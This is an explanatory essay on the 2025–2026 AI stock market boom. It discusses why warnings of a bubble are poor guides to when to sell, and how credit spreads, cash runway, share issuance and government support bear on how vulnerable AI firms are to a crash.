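The cost of selling early depends heavily on when one measures it. Suppose an investor sold $100,000 of Nasdaq shares on 8 October 2025 and earned 4% a year on the cash. When the shares reached a record high a year later, the investor had $104,000, while the shares would have been worth about $119,800. By 4 December 2026, the cash had grown to about $104,700 and the shares would have been worth about $105,000, leaving out small dividends. At the peak, the investor could not have known that the gap would nearly close.

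Selling because of a statistical test would have been harder to endure. Basele and colleagues found a bubble that was still present when their data ended in January 2025. Selling at the end of that month would have looked wise in April, after new tariffs had helped push the Nasdaq down 22%. But by its October 2026 record, the index was 41% above the level at which the investor had sold.

Smaller falls did not reliably mark the end either. MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026) counted three falls of at least 10% in that index by 2 November. Anyone who sold after the first or second, thinking it was the final collapse, sold too soon. The third may turn out to be the start of that collapse. In early December the technology analyst Luke Lango told Xinhua that sellers were "running out of ammunition", but a few calm sessions could not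 show whether he was right, and AI shares fell again that week.

Warnings also look more accurate in hindsight because people remember those that came before a crash. A fair count would include every warning, whether or not a crash followed, as well as crashes that nobody warned about. The Bank of England's statement was about risk, so the rise over the following year does not prove it wrong, but the statement was little help in deciding when to sell.

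### Judging vulnerability instead

A lender can often tell that a company would fail without new money, even if nobody knows when investors will refuse to provide it. For example, a developer with $40 billion in cash that spends $10 billion more each quarter than it takes in can last for one year. A $20 billion government loan would extend that to 18 months. The developer could cut its spending, and investors could lose confidence much sooner, so neither figure predicts when it will fail. It is still clearly more vulnerable than a company whose income covers its spending.

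Another sign is the credit spread, the extra interest a company pays above what a safe government pays. Apart from the extra return lenders demand for taking risk, the spread is roughly the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of the loan that lenders would lose. If the chance is 5% and the loss is 60%, the spread should be about three percentage points. A wider spread suggests that lenders see more danger, and it makes new debt more expensive for a company that depends on borrowing.

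Public support can make this sign misleading. If the same lenders see an even chance that the government would repay them in full, they will accept a spread of only 1.5 points. The company is just as likely to run out of money, but its debt looks half as risky. Other signs have similar weaknesses:

| Sign | Why it matters | How support can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Wide credit spreads | lenders expect more defaults | lenders charge less if they expect a rescue |
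| Little cash left | the company soon needs new funding | a public loan postpones the need |
| Heavy sales of new shares | new shares use up buyers' money | state purchases absorb some of them |
| Larger price swings | they often accompany rises that end in a crash | state trading can smooth prices |
| Falling rents for AI chips | builders may have added too much capacity | public contracts can fill idle servers |

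Greenwood and colleagues found that booms that ended in a crash tended to have larger price swings and heavy share sales. Their prices also tended to accelerate, and newer companies' shares rose more than older ones'. Revenue growth did not help distinguish US booms that crashed from those that lasted. AI companies' rapid revenue growth may justify high valuations, but on this evidence it does not show that a crash is unlikely.

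AI markets showed several signs of vulnerability by late 2026. The big builders had little free cash flow left, companies were selling record amounts of debt and shares, and insurance against a default by CoreWeave had become extremely expensive. Some companies were in less danger than others, since Nvidia was still very profitable and Microsoft still brought in more cash than it spent. Investors can use these signs to help decide which companies could survive a long period with little new funding.

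A pension fund can act on evidence of a bubble without predicting when it will end. If a 40% fall in AI shares would leave the fund unable to pay pensions, it owns too many of those shares, whether the fall comes next month or in ten years. A bank can test its loans to data centres in the same way. Both should do the calculation without assuming a government rescue, because the government may not decide whether to help until after the losses occur.
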